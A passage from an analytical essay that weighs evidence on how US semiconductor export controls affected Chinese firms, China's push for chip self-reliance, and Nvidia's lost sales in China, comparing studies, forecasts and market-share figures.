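| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | no significant change |
| Solvency ratio | no significant change |

The fall in revenue was 35% after one year and 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Listed companies also shrank under a second method, which repeatedly paired each one with a randomly chosen similar company in the same industry. Electronics and computer companies lost revenue fastest.

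The evidence for the direction of the effect is convincing, but the percentages may be too high. The calculation uses logarithms, and the paper doesn't explain how it converted the results into percentages. If the reported 58% is simply a coefficient of −0.58, the average fall is actually 44%, and the reported 82% should be 56%.

The sample also leaves out many of the companies that matter most. Its listed companies averaged 637 employees, with a standard deviation of 373, so giants such as Huawei are either missing or counted at a fraction of their real size. Albertson and colleagues required at least three years of accounts after the listing, which excludes companies that closed and nearly all those listed in the large waves of 2023 and 2024. The unchanged solvency ratio therefore describes survivors and doesn't show whether listing drove others out of business.

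Other errors could make the losses look too large. A listed company can move business to a new sister company that isn't on the list, so its revenue falls more than the group's. Customers may also switch to an unlisted Chinese rival, in which case the listed company does shrink, but China as a whole loses less than that company.

Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. This is compatible with a large fall in revenue, because the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the new parts were as good or as plentiful. Neither result suggests that listing made these companies stronger financially. The patent studies reach different conclusions about whether it made them more inventive.

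### Who sells instead

In the CSIS debate *Back & Forth 5*, the opponent of Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that America's position relative to China matters more. The opponent sees the real danger as foreign companies selling China what American companies can't. China would then progress faster, and America would lose its lead.

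*Throwing sand in the chips*, by economists at the European Commission's research centre, tests whether such diversion happened. It covers four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023 that applied to all buyers in China, and leaves out the Entity List. Like Makioka and Zhang's study of Japan's controls, it uses difference-in-differences across products and destination countries. In *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, Hayakawa (2024) studied similar questions for both the listings and the October 2022 controls, and got some very different results.

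| Exports to China | *Throwing sand in the chips*, to August 2024 | Hayakawa, to September 2023, after the October 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | down 22% to 36% | quantity of processors down 56% |
| American chipmaking equipment | no significant change | down 63% |
| Japanese equipment | up 65% | no significant change |
| European equipment | EU up 139% | Netherlands down, after allowing for last-minute buying |
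| Singaporean equipment | up 94% | not estimated |

Much of the disagreement about American equipment sales comes from what each study compares them with. If American sales to China stayed at 100 while other countries' sales there doubled from 100 to 200, the two methods would give different results. The Commission's economists compare American sales to China with American sales elsewhere, so they would find no change if sales elsewhere also stayed level. Hayakawa adjusts for changes in China's imports of the same product from all suppliers, so he would find that American sales fell by half. That fall would be relative to other suppliers, since the amount American companies sold did not change. Hayakawa notes that his method exaggerates the American fall if the export controls themselves pushed Chinese buyers towards other countries.

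The Commission's estimate for the other exporters is the weaker one. The American rule affected all Chinese purchases of a controlled product at the same time, so the calculation can't fully separate the rule's effect from a rise in China's own demand for that product. Chinese chipmakers were also expanding under older government plans. When the economists allowed for China's demand for broader groups of products, the estimated average increase in equipment exports from countries other than the US fell from 66% to 37%, though it remained significant.

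Some of the increase probably came from Chinese buyers rushing to purchase equipment before new export controls took effect. Japan restricted equipment exports in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September, and buyers had months of warning. Hayakawa at first found no significant change in Dutch equipment exports after October 2022, but he found a fall once he accounted separately for purchases from April 2023 on. The Commission's estimate covers both the rush and the following year. The extra purchases would count as lasting diversion only if they were more than orders brought forward.

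In the paper's later version, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (2026), Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino argue that controls may redirect supply chains instead of constraining them. This fits the equipment figures, but customs categories don't separate the most advanced machines from older ones. If China bought more older machines while the controls kept out the most advanced ones, diversion would have weakened the controls without making them backfire.

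#### Steady exports, losing suppliers

Hayakawa found no significant change in American processor exports to China after the US listed Huawei. One reason may be that officials refused licences for 5G products but approved some for 4G. Huawei's competitors, such as Xiaomi, may also have bought more American chips as they took over its customers.

The New York Fed study compares Huawei's suppliers with other companies that export to China. If those companies gained some of the business that the suppliers lost, the gap between the two groups overstates the loss to the American economy. For example, if one supplier loses $10 million in sales and a similar exporter gains $4 million, the estimated effect is a loss of $14 million, although American sales fell by only $6 million.

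After SMIC was listed, the total value of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China also stayed about the same, but Chinese companies seem to have bought different equipment. The average price fell by 44% while the quantity rose by 88%. Hayakawa suggests that American companies sold more machines for older kinds of chips, partly because buyers were preparing for tighter restrictions.

### Research budgets in a boom

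Lost sales would threaten American leadership mainly by reducing research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the US and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation.

These are the companies' actual figures, but they describe only what happened with the controls in place. The October 2022 controls came a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the AI boom that followed gave chip companies the money and the reasons to spend more on research. Research spending could therefore have grown even if the controls held it back. A better test would compare companies that depended heavily on China with similar ones that didn't, but it would work only if the AI boom affected both groups equally. That is doubtful because Nvidia,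 for example, sold a great deal to China and gained more from the boom than almost any other company.

Simulations have the opposite weakness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that Castro leads, has estimated that American companies would lose $77 billion if the US and China ended all chip trade with each other. The estimate compares the present with a clear alternative, but that alternative has not happened, so the figure depends on assumptions about how customers and competitors would respond. It can't be evidence of what the existing controls have cost.

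An earlier forecast, ITIF's *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), put lost exports at $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion over five years, depending on how strict the rules were, and the number of jobs at risk at 18,000 to 74,000. Both ends of the range work out to about 1,300 jobs per $1 billion of exports, so the job figures add little evidence beyond the export figures.

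A simulation can still help an official who has to choose a policy before there are any results. Researchers can check it later if the government adopts something close to the policy in the model. The five years covered by ITIF's 2019 forecast have passed, but in that time the government relied mainly on the Entity List and, from 2022, on controls on advanced chips. Because these differ from the policy ITIF modeled, even an accurate count of lost exports would not show whether the model was right.

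## The October 2022 chip controls: separating their effect from China's existing industrial plans

Researchers studying the Entity List could compare listed companies with unlisted ones. The October 2022 US rules don't allow that comparison because they restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines for making advanced chips, to every buyer in China. They also came eight years after China set up a state fund to build its own chip industry. To judge whether the controls sped up that industry, researchers have to estimate how far it would have advanced under the earlier plans alone.

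### The case that the controls sped China up

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell write in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls have "clearly accelerated Beijing's long-standing drive for semiconductor self-reliance". They explain that Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, but companies resisted because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since Washington might cut off any of them next. A subsidy can pay for a factory, but a new supplier also needs customers who will tolerate its early faults, and the controls may have created such customers.

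Chinese-made machines had 10–15% of China's market for chipmaking equipment before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. According to *Where Are They Now*, from the newsletter Eye on China, China's own production covered under 10% of its AI chip use in 2020 and 41% in 2025.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell accept that China wanted self-reliance long before the controls, and that the controls have so far kept it from making chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations, with more transistors in the same area). Their claim is about how fast China is moving, but figures from before and after the controls can't show how fast it would have moved without them.

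### Which plans came first

| Date | China | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Science plan calls for self-sufficiency in chips | |
| 2014 | State chip fund, first round: about $20 billion | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025: home production to cover 40% of chip use by 2020 and 70% by 2025 | |
| 2018 | Officials stop using the name "Made in China 2025" | US cuts off ZTE (April) |
| 2019 | State chip fund, second round: about $28 billion | US lists Huawei (May); Dutch government cancels a licence to sell SMIC its most advanced printing machine (July) |
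| 2020 | | US restricts foreign-made chips for Huawei (August) and lists SMIC (December) |
| 2022 | | Controls on advanced chips and equipment for all of China (October) |
| 2023 | | Japan and the Netherlands restrict equipment; US tightens its rules |
| 2024 | State chip fund, third round: $47.5 billion (May); telecom operators must reportedly remove foreign chips by 2027 | |

Made in China 2025 is a confounder because the Chinese government adopted it three years before the ZTE ban and would have pursued it anyway. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which the US Chamber of Commerce commissioned, concludes that the programme continued under other names after 2018. Tax breaks for innovation grew by an average of 28.8% a year between 2018 and 2022, a period almost entirely before the October 2022 controls.

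The state chip fund is harder to classify. Its three rounds began at five-year intervals, so the third looks like the next instalment of an existing programme, but its size may be partly a response to the controls. The second round was 40% larger than the first, and the third, which CSIS's *Collateral Damage* dates to May 2024, was 70% larger than the second. If the third round had also grown by 40%, it would have been about $39 billion, which leaves about $8 billion as a possible response to the controls. If it would otherwise have stayed at the second round's $28 billion, the response was nearly $20 billion. Either way, most of the money would have come without the controls. Very little of the third round's money can have produced chips by 2025, because factories take years to build.

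The purchasing rules are the best candidates for something the controls provoked. Besides the order to telecom operators, *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that China now approves new chip factories only if at least half of their new equipment is Chinese. The aim of replacing imports goes back to at least 2006, but these rules pursue it more strictly. They are a mediator if the controls caused them. But China was also about to miss its 70% target by a wide margin, and officials who had failed with subsidies might have turned to compulsion anyway.

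Much of the best evidence of a Chinese reaction concerns the 2018 ZTE ban, so it can't show an effect of rules issued four years later. According to the CSIS equipment study, the central government responded to the ban by telling local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip industry. Gregory Allen, who wrote the study, suggests that by 2022 the interest of the Chinese government and Chinese customers was already close to its maximum, so the new controls could add little. The claim that American policy accelerated China's efforts is therefore stronger for policy since 2018 as a whole than for the October 2022 controls.

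### Why nobody can build a synthetic China

A synthetic control requires donor countries that resemble the restricted country, and China has none. In 2020 it bought 36% of the world's chips, more than any possible donor. Cai and Li (2025) faced the same problem in *Econometric evaluation of the China–US trade war effects*, which estimates what China's trade would have been without the 2018 tariffs. They used a more flexible method, a regression that can give other countries any weight, even a negative one, but still conceded that no country or group of countries could fully replicate China's trade.

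The best donors would be other countries with large chip industries, but the controls affected them too. Kim and Cho (2024), in *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports*, found that South Korea's chip exports to China fell by 14% after October 2022, and its memory-chip exports by 32%. Memory chips were also in a slump, so the controls may not account for all of these declines. *Throwing sand in the chips*, by European Commission economists, estimates that Taiwan's exports to China fell by 26% for chips and 38% for chipmaking equipment. A synthetic China made up largely of Taiwan and South Korea would shrink because of the controls, so the real China would seem to have sped up. Japan would cause the opposite error in a study of equipment, because its equipment makers sold more to China after the controls.

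The years before October 2022 also don't provide a clean baseline, because they include four years of earlier American measures. Starting in April 2018 avoids that problem, but then a researcher can't separate the effect of the October 2022 rules from everything else. Even those rules didn't take full effect at once. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 chips to stay just under the new limits, and the US didn't restrict them until 2023.

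Chinese companies also stockpiled chips and chipmaking equipment. Huawei had collected several years' supply of American chips before the US closed the gaps in its rules. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, two Dutch equipment makers, said their Chinese customers would probably soon buy less because they were still "digesting" earlier purchases. Some of the machines had probably not yet been installed. Stockpiles can hide a control's harm for a while and make a later fall in imports look like progress towards self-sufficiency.

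Simple before-and-after comparisons are no better. China's chip output and imports both fell in 2022, but mostly before the October controls. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell write that output fell by 9.8% that year "following the imposition of export controls". The controls applied for only the last twelve weeks, however. If output had been level until then, it would have had to fall by about 40% in those weeks to bring the whole year down by 9.8%. The number of chips China imported was already down 12.8% in the first nine months, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Semiconductor Blackhole' in China, Imports Plunge 13% This Year*.

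Researchers disagree on whether China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose or fell. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the Korean research institute KIEP, reports a 32.5% decline. The Commission's economists found that total equipment imports rose sharply and in December 2023 were nearly double their level a year earlier. Timing may explain part of the difference. The economists found that the increase in other countries' sales to China became clear only about eight months after a new control, so a study that ended early would have missed it.

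### A forecast as the counterfactual

Another way to estimate what would have happened without the controls is to use a forecast made before them. The forecaster did not know about the controls, so the gap between the forecast and the outcome is an estimate of their effect, mixed with the effects of everything else the forecaster failed to foresee.

*China Forecast to Fall Far Short* (2021), published in January of that year by the market research firm IC Insights, reported that factories in China made $22.7 billion worth of chips in 2020, or 15.9% of the $143.4 billion the country bought. It forecast $43.2 billion in 2025, or 19.4% of the market. *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), from IC Insights' successor, TechInsights, estimated the outcome.

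| 2025 | Forecast, January 2021 | Estimate, November 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production in China | $43.2 billion | $33.6 billion | −22% |
| Chinese chip market | $222.7 billion | $183.0 billion | −18% |
| Production as a share of the market | 19.4% | 18.4% | −1.0 point |

The forecast market is the production forecast divided by the self-sufficiency forecast, or 43.2 / 0.194 = 222.7. IC Insights had expected production to grow by 13.7% a year, but it grew by about 8%. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that the controls slowed China's chip production and left its self-sufficiency slightly lower than it would have been. It does not support the claim that the controls sped production up.

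The smaller market accounts for about $7.3 billion of the $9.6 billion shortfall in production, and the lower share for about $2.3 billion. This is because China would have produced $40.9 billion of chips if it had bought $222.7 billion and made 18.4% of them.

The controls may have shrunk China's chip market, because chips that Nvidia can't sell there don't count as sales. This makes the self-sufficiency rate an unreliable measure of a control's effect. TechInsights' production estimate and IC Insights' market forecast would give a rate of 15.1%, lower than in 2020. The rate can also rise while production falls. IC Insights estimated that China's production fell from $23.8 billion in 2018 to $22.7 billion in 2020, but the rate rose from 15.3% to 15.9% because the market shrank faster.

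### Checking the forecaster

IC Insights published its January 2021 forecast 20 months after the US listed Huawei and a month after it listed SMIC. The firm had already allowed for whatever it thought those measures would do, so the forecast doesn't represent a world without controls. Three other forecasts help show how much the choice of forecast matters. Electronic Design's *China IC Production Forecast to Grow at 15% CAGR* (2019) reports one from January 2019, after the ZTE ban but before the Huawei listing. The others are in IC Insights' *China to Fall Far Short of its “Made-in-China 2025” Goal* (2020) and *China-Based IC Production to Represent 21.2% of China IC Market in 2026* (2022). The last dates from May 2022, five months before the October controls.

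Each forecast covers five years, but they end in different years. To compare them, the table uses a rate that changes by the same amount every year, and extends the two oldest forecasts to 2025.

| Forecast | Starting rate | Forecast rate | Implied rate in 2021 | Implied rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 15.3% (2018) | 20.5% (2023) | 18.4% | 22.6% |
| January 2020 | 15.7% (2019) | 20.7% (2024) | 17.7% | 21.7% |
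| January 2021 | 15.9% (2020) | 19.4% (2025) | 16.6% | 19.4% |
| May 2022 | 16.7% (2021) | 21.2% (2026) | – | 20.3% |
| Later estimate | | | 16.7% | 18.4% |

The 2025 outcome is 1.0 to 4.2 percentage points below the four forecasts. The May 2022 forecast is the best counterfactual for the October 2022 controls because it already reflected the earlier American measures. The outcome is 1.9 points below that forecast.

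The 2021 column works as a placebo test because it predates the October 2022 controls. For that year, the January 2019 forecast was 1.7 points too high and the January 2020 forecast was 1.0 point too high, so IC Insights was overestimating China's progress by roughly half a point a year. If its May 2022 forecast erred at the same rate, it would have been about 2 points too high by 2025 with no effect from the controls, which is almost exactly the shortfall that occurred.

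This placebo test has weaknesses. The Huawei and SMIC listings may have caused some of the early misses, and the January 2021 forecast was nearly exact for 2021. A miss of 2 points either way seems ordinary for these forecasts. An error of that size could mask an acceleration or slowdown worth 2 points of the Chinese market, or nearly $4 billion of chips a year, but not a dramatic acceleration in total chip production.

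The data could still hide a faster rise of Chinese companies, because IC Insights and TechInsights count every factory in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. In 2021 Chinese companies made only $12.3 billion of the $31.2 billion total, and foreign companies made the other $18.9 billion. If foreign companies still made that much in 2025, Chinese companies made $14.7 billion, a modest gain over four years. If the controls had led foreign companies to halve their production in China, Chinese companies would have made about $24 billion, nearly double their 2021 output. But even a fast rise after 2022 wouldn't prove that growth had accelerated, because Chinese companies' output had already risen by 48% between 2020 and 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage and before the October 2022 controls.

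The definitions may also have changed when TechInsights took over the series. The Commission's economists used TechInsights data to describe a rise of up to 18 percentage points in China's share of world chip output during 2023. That rise doesn't fit with $33.6 billion of production in 2025, because IC Insights had expected even $43.2 billion to be only 7.5% of the world market. The economists' figure may count wafers or factory capacity instead of dollars, or it may be a mistake.

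### How the rate can be 18%, 33% or 41%

Other published self-sufficiency rates often measure something else. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) gives 33% for 2024, a figure from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* (2025) gives two figures for China's foundries, factories that make chips designed by other companies.

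| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 6.6% (2021) | chips that Chinese companies made in China, as a share of the Chinese market (IC Insights) |
| 18.4% (2025) | chips that any company made in China, as a share of the Chinese market (TechInsights) |
| 33% (2024) | the share of China's chip supply that Chinese companies provide (TrendForce) |
| 41% (2025) | AI chips only (Eye on China) |
| 71% | foundry capacity in China, compared with the needs of its electronics factories (Yole Group) |
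| 112% | the same capacity, compared with the electronics that people in China buy (Yole Group) |

Yole Group's rates of 71% and 112% describe the same factories. The first is relative to the electronics China assembles, and the second is relative to the electronics it buys. China assembles 1.58 times as many electronics as it buys and exports the surplus, so the second rate is 71% × 1.58 = 112%.

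Prices may explain much of the difference between 18% and 33%. Suppose a foundry charges $30 to make a chip that a Chinese design company then sells for $100. IC Insights counts $30 of production, whereas a measure of what Chinese companies supply could count $100. The 33% may also include chips that Chinese companies design but have made abroad, which would not be production in China. Most of the apparent fivefold increase in self-sufficiency, from 6.6% in 2021 to 33% in 2024, could therefore come from the change of definition.

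The 41% for AI chips has a bigger problem, because the controls directly shrink the denominator. If the US banned all AI chip sales to China and smuggled chips didn't count, China's rate would rise to 100% even if Chinese companies made no more chips than before. Some of the rise since 2020 is real growth in Chinese production, but we can't tell how much from the rate alone, especially now that Beijing has also told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips.

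The 70% target is just as poor a counterfactual, because it was what officials hoped for. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell estimate that China-made chips covered about 30% of domestic consumption in 2025, but the 40-point shortfall doesn't show that the controls worked. In January 2019, more than three years before the controls, IC Insights already expected China to fall far short of the target (*China IC Production Forecast to Show a Strong 15% 2018-2023 CAGR*, 2019). China-made chips' share of consumption was then 15.3%, with two years left to reach 40%.

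### Chipmaking equipment

Equipment offers the best evidence of acceleration. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% to 35% in one year, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by TrendForce (2026). The rise came around the time of reports that half of new equipment had to be Chinese. American toolmakers have also told CSIS that their sales in China are growing much more slowly than they would if Chinese chipmakers weren't designing their factories to avoid American machines. The toolmakers know their customers well, but they also want looser controls.

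The longer rise, from 10–15% before the controls to 35% now, is less certain because the figures come from different sources. CSIS calculated a share of 9.6% for 2023 in its equipment study, and the research firm Bernstein estimated 15%. Neither figure is above the range from before the controls. A jump from that level to the association's 25% in 2024 would be extraordinary, and much of it probably comes from a different way of counting. Only the rise from 25% to 35% compares figures counted the same way.

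Stockpiling could also explain part of that step. Suppose Chinese chipmakers buy $10 billion of Chinese machines and $30 billion of foreign ones, so the Chinese share is 25%. If they then cut their foreign purchases to $18.6 billion because they have stocked up, the Chinese share rises to 35% even though Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. The foreign toolmakers' warnings about "digestion" make some fall in foreign purchases likely.

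Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell point out that 35% beats the Made in China 2025 target of 30%, but the two figures are not comparable. The 35% covers all equipment, while the 30% target in the 2015 roadmap, as CSIS's equipment study lists it, applied to equipment for 14- to 20-nanometre chips. The three think the gains probably come from machines for older chips.

Allen collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers. It grew very fast from 2015 on, and the growth rate slowed somewhat after 2021. Because the fast growth began before the controls, it is evidence against a simple story in which the controls started a boom. Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. The 2022 controls stopped American companies from selling parts and expertise to Chinese toolmakers, and the rush to buy foreign machines may have temporarily taken away their customers. He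 says the data aren't enough to tell which is right. The data also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish accounts and may be among the most important.

### Other industries as the comparison

If no other country is a good comparison for China, another Chinese industry might be. Allen points to solar cells and electric cars, which China came to dominate without any American export controls. China makes most of the equipment used to produce solar cells, and one of its leading suppliers of that equipment, Naura, also makes chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies gained market share from foreign ones in every sector that Made in China 2025 targeted. It lists commercial aircraft, high-end machine tools and the most advanced chips among the remaining gaps.

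The comparison shows that Chinese industries can advance very fast without a foreign ban, so fast progress in chips is weak evidence that a ban caused it. It can't show that the controls slowed progress in chips, because chips are also much harder to make. Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies did best where production needed a lot of capital, where the home market was large, or where no foreign company already led the field. Advanced chips have entrenched foreign leaders, so China might be behind in them under any American policy. Bernstein compared parts of the chip industry and similarly concluded that progress depended more on the product's complexity and market than on whether the US had restricted it.

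Relaxing a control offers another test. If the controls were driving China's push for its own chips, loosening them should have weakened that push. In December 2025 the US said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Two months later, Tang and Tran observed in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) that the change did not appear to be altering China's plans. This could mean that China would have pursued self-reliance anyway, or that the controls destroyed Chinese buyers' trust in American suppliers and a new licence can't restore it. Two months is also too short to see much effect.

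### Mature chips

The controls' effect may differ between mature chips (roughly 28 nanometres and older) and advanced ones. The controls did not restrict mature chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machines. According to Shivakumar and his co-authors, China's capacity to make mature chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is about half of the world total. The head of an industry association's Chinese branch, quoted by TrendForce, gives a much lower share of 25% in 2024, rising to 42% by 2028. The expansion is large on either figure, and much of it was under way before October 2022. The Commission's economists link a surge in Chinese output in 2023 to new factories resulting from long-planned state investment.

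The controls could have added to this growth in two ways. Customers who feared further restrictions had a reason to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese factories could meet the extra demand for older chips. Chinese chipmakers that couldn't buy the most advanced machines also bought more of the older kind. Allen thinks China would have expanded massively whatever the US did, but that the controls shifted its effort from the most advanced chips towards older ones.

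If he is right, the controls sped up China's self-reliance in mature chips, though by an unknown amount on top of a large existing trend. That would hurt Western makers of those chips, but it would not be a backfire in the strict sense, because the October 2022 controls aimed to limit China's advanced computing and its ability to make advanced chips.

### Advanced chips

For advanced chips, the decisive measure came before 2022. The most advanced chip-printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML makes them. SMIC had ordered one, but the Dutch government cancelled the export licence in 2019 under American pressure. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without that decision, SMIC would probably have received its first machine in 2019, bought many more, expanded rapidly with state funding, and become the world's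 second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC.

The first step is close to certain, since SMIC had already ordered a machine. SMIC would very likely have bought more. Whether it would have reached second place in the world is a guess, because the machines don't guarantee success. Samsung and Intel have had them for years and remain far behind TSMC. But the ban on EUV machines still held China back if SMIC would have made more advanced chips with them than it makes without them, even if it never reached second place.

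The October 2022 controls went beyond the EUV ban by cutting off other advanced tools and expert help. Industry sources told CSIS that before the controls, foreign toolmakers sometimes even did research for Chinese customers on how to make advanced chips. It is hard to say how much the new rules added to the effect of the EUV ban, and claims that "the chip controls" stopped China at 7 nanometres usually combine the two.

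Limits on production also weaken the argument that the controls help Chinese suppliers by giving them customers. New customers help a supplier that has factories but no buyers, as was often the case for Chinese makers of equipment and mature chips. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world because it couldn't meet demand even in China. More customers can't raise Huawei's output in the short run, although the income may pay for research that raises it later.

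Recent estimates of the gap are consistent with this. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and expects it to reach 141,000 by early 2028. Cottier and Bye attribute the weakness of Huawei's chips to the export controls. China has plenty of electricity, so a power shortage doesn't explain the gap. But American companies also spend far more on data centres, which would leave a gap even without controls. Comparing two sites can't show how much of the gap is due to each cause.

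A longer report by Epoch AI on Huawei's plans contains evidence for both sides. Huawei's chips need special fast memory, and Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese companies learn to make the memory. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period, because Huawei remains stuck at 5 to 7 nanometres. The memory forecast would fit controls that were pushing China to make its own, while the computing power forecast would fit controls that were holding it back.

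*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200 chips, if the US allowed their export in 2026, would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If China agreed to buy the chips, the controls would be depriving it of computing power equal to at least two years of its own production, a large effect in the direction the US intended.

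Any acceleration at the frontier has therefore yet to happen. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell cite reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. If Chinese factories use such machines before 2030, many people will credit the controls. But the September 2015 roadmap already called for China to produce EUV machines before 2030. To show that the controls brought them forward, a researcher would have to estimate when China would have had them anyway. If ASML's machines had been on sale, Chinese companies would have had much less reason to build their own.

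## Nvidia's lost sales in China: dividing responsibility between two governments

Nvidia's lost sales look easier to measure than the speed of China's chip industry, because the company has to publish its accounts. In ten weeks of early 2025, it sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 AI chips to China. Then Washington required a licence and sales stopped. Critics count the lost sales as damage the controls did to an American company. But when Washington let Nvidia sell again, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying, and most of the sales did not come back.

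### What Nvidia could sell, and what it sold

Nvidia lists the American rules in its quarterly report of August 2026. In August 2022 the US began requiring licences to sell China the A100 and H100, Nvidia's best AI chips at the time. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to the weaker A800 and H800, and to buyers anywhere with a Chinese parent company. Nvidia then offered China the H20, designed to stay within the new limits.

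On 9 April 2025 the US told Nvidia that the H20 also needed an export licence. Nvidia (2025) reported that this left $2.5 billion of H20 chips unshipped that quarter and cost it $4.5 billion in excess stock and purchase commitments. In late July the Trump administration reversed course as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025). The US granted licences for the H20 in August and for the more powerful H200 in February 2026.

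| Period | American rule | Sales of that chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 9 April 2025 | H20 needs no licence | $4.6 billion |
| 28 April to 27 July 2025 | H20 needs a licence | none |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Some H20 licences | about $60 million |
| 27 April to 26 July 2026 | Some H200 licences | under $0.9 billion |
| 27 July to 25 October 2026 | Some H200 licences | $2.4 billion |

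The $60 million comes from *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report. The July 2026 figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia said only that these sales were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion. The $2.4 billion may include other chips of the H200's generation.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Beijing was limiting imports, but there are other possible reasons. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that new American export rules had come out the day before. Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 sales, had resigned the previous week, though he was chief executive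 again when he testified on 3 December.

Beijing's actions are much less well documented. Nvidia says the Chinese government discouraged customers from buying, importing or using its data-centre chips, including those designed to comply with American rules, and encouraged them to buy from Chinese competitors. It also says Beijing restricted sales of the H20 and the H200 after Washington had licensed them. But Nvidia quotes no Chinese order, and the only Chinese action it dates precisely is an antitrust finding of 15 September 2025. Establishing exactly when Beijing told companies not to buy would require the notices themselves, or consistent accounts from several of the companies that received them.

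### Figures that don't measure sales to China

Nvidia also publishes its revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters. Revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong nearly doubled, from $4.0 billion in the quarter ending July 2025 to $7.9 billion a year later. This increase does not show that the controls had stopped hurting Nvidia's sales in China. Nvidia sold no H20 chips there in the first of those quarters, and its licensed H200 sales there were under $0.9 billion in the second.

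So about $7 billion of the later figure came from something else. Nvidia can still sell gaming and workstation chips to China, but its worldwide revenue from gaming, PCs, workstations and cars was only $7.2 billion that quarter. Much of the "Chinese" revenue was therefore probably for other products, or for goods that Chinese and Hong Kong companies bought for use elsewhere. Nvidia warns that the final customer may be in another country.

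Revenue billed to Singapore, by contrast, can overstate Chinese demand if readers assume the chips went on to China. That revenue rose 80% to $10.1 billion in the quarter ending July 2025, but Nvidia said American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre chips billed there, according to Fortune. The whole amount therefore can't be counted as Chinese demand, though Nvidia's figure doesn't establish where every chip ended up.

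#### The 95% and 55% market shares

Commentators often say that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 95% in 2022 to about 55% in 2025. Nvidia's accounts report sales, not market shares, so they can't confirm either number. Eye on China estimates that Chinese production covered 41% of the country's AI chip use in 2025. That leaves 59% for all foreign suppliers, which is compatible with 55% for Nvidia. But the two estimates may use the same data, in which case their agreement isn't additional evidence for either.

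Before subtracting one market share from the other, a reader would need to know who calculated each and what they counted. Suppose Nvidia and its Chinese rivals each sell 50 chips, but Nvidia charges twice as much. Nvidia then has 50% of the market by number of chips and 67% by value. Counting smuggled chips, or chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, can also change the result.

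A share for the whole of 2025 also averages two very different periods. Nvidia sold H20 chips to China freely until 9 April and sold almost none there afterwards. Even if the 55% figure is correct, it describes both periods poorly.

### Lifting the restriction to see what happens

A reversal test is a way to judge a restriction's effect by what happens after it is lifted. If a ban caused sales to fall from 100 to zero, lifting it should bring them back towards 100. A quick return would be strong evidence that the ban caused the fall, because any other cause would have had to end at the same time. If sales don't return, the result is harder to interpret, because a ban can do damage that outlasts it. A customer who has spent a year rewriting software for another company's chips may not want to switch back.

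The H20 seems almost ideal for this test because Washington allowed it, blocked it and allowed it again within five months. Before the April rule, Nvidia was selling about $63 million worth a day ($4.6 billion over 73 days). Under the licences that began in August, it sold about $60 million worth in roughly six months, or about one day's sales at the earlier rate.

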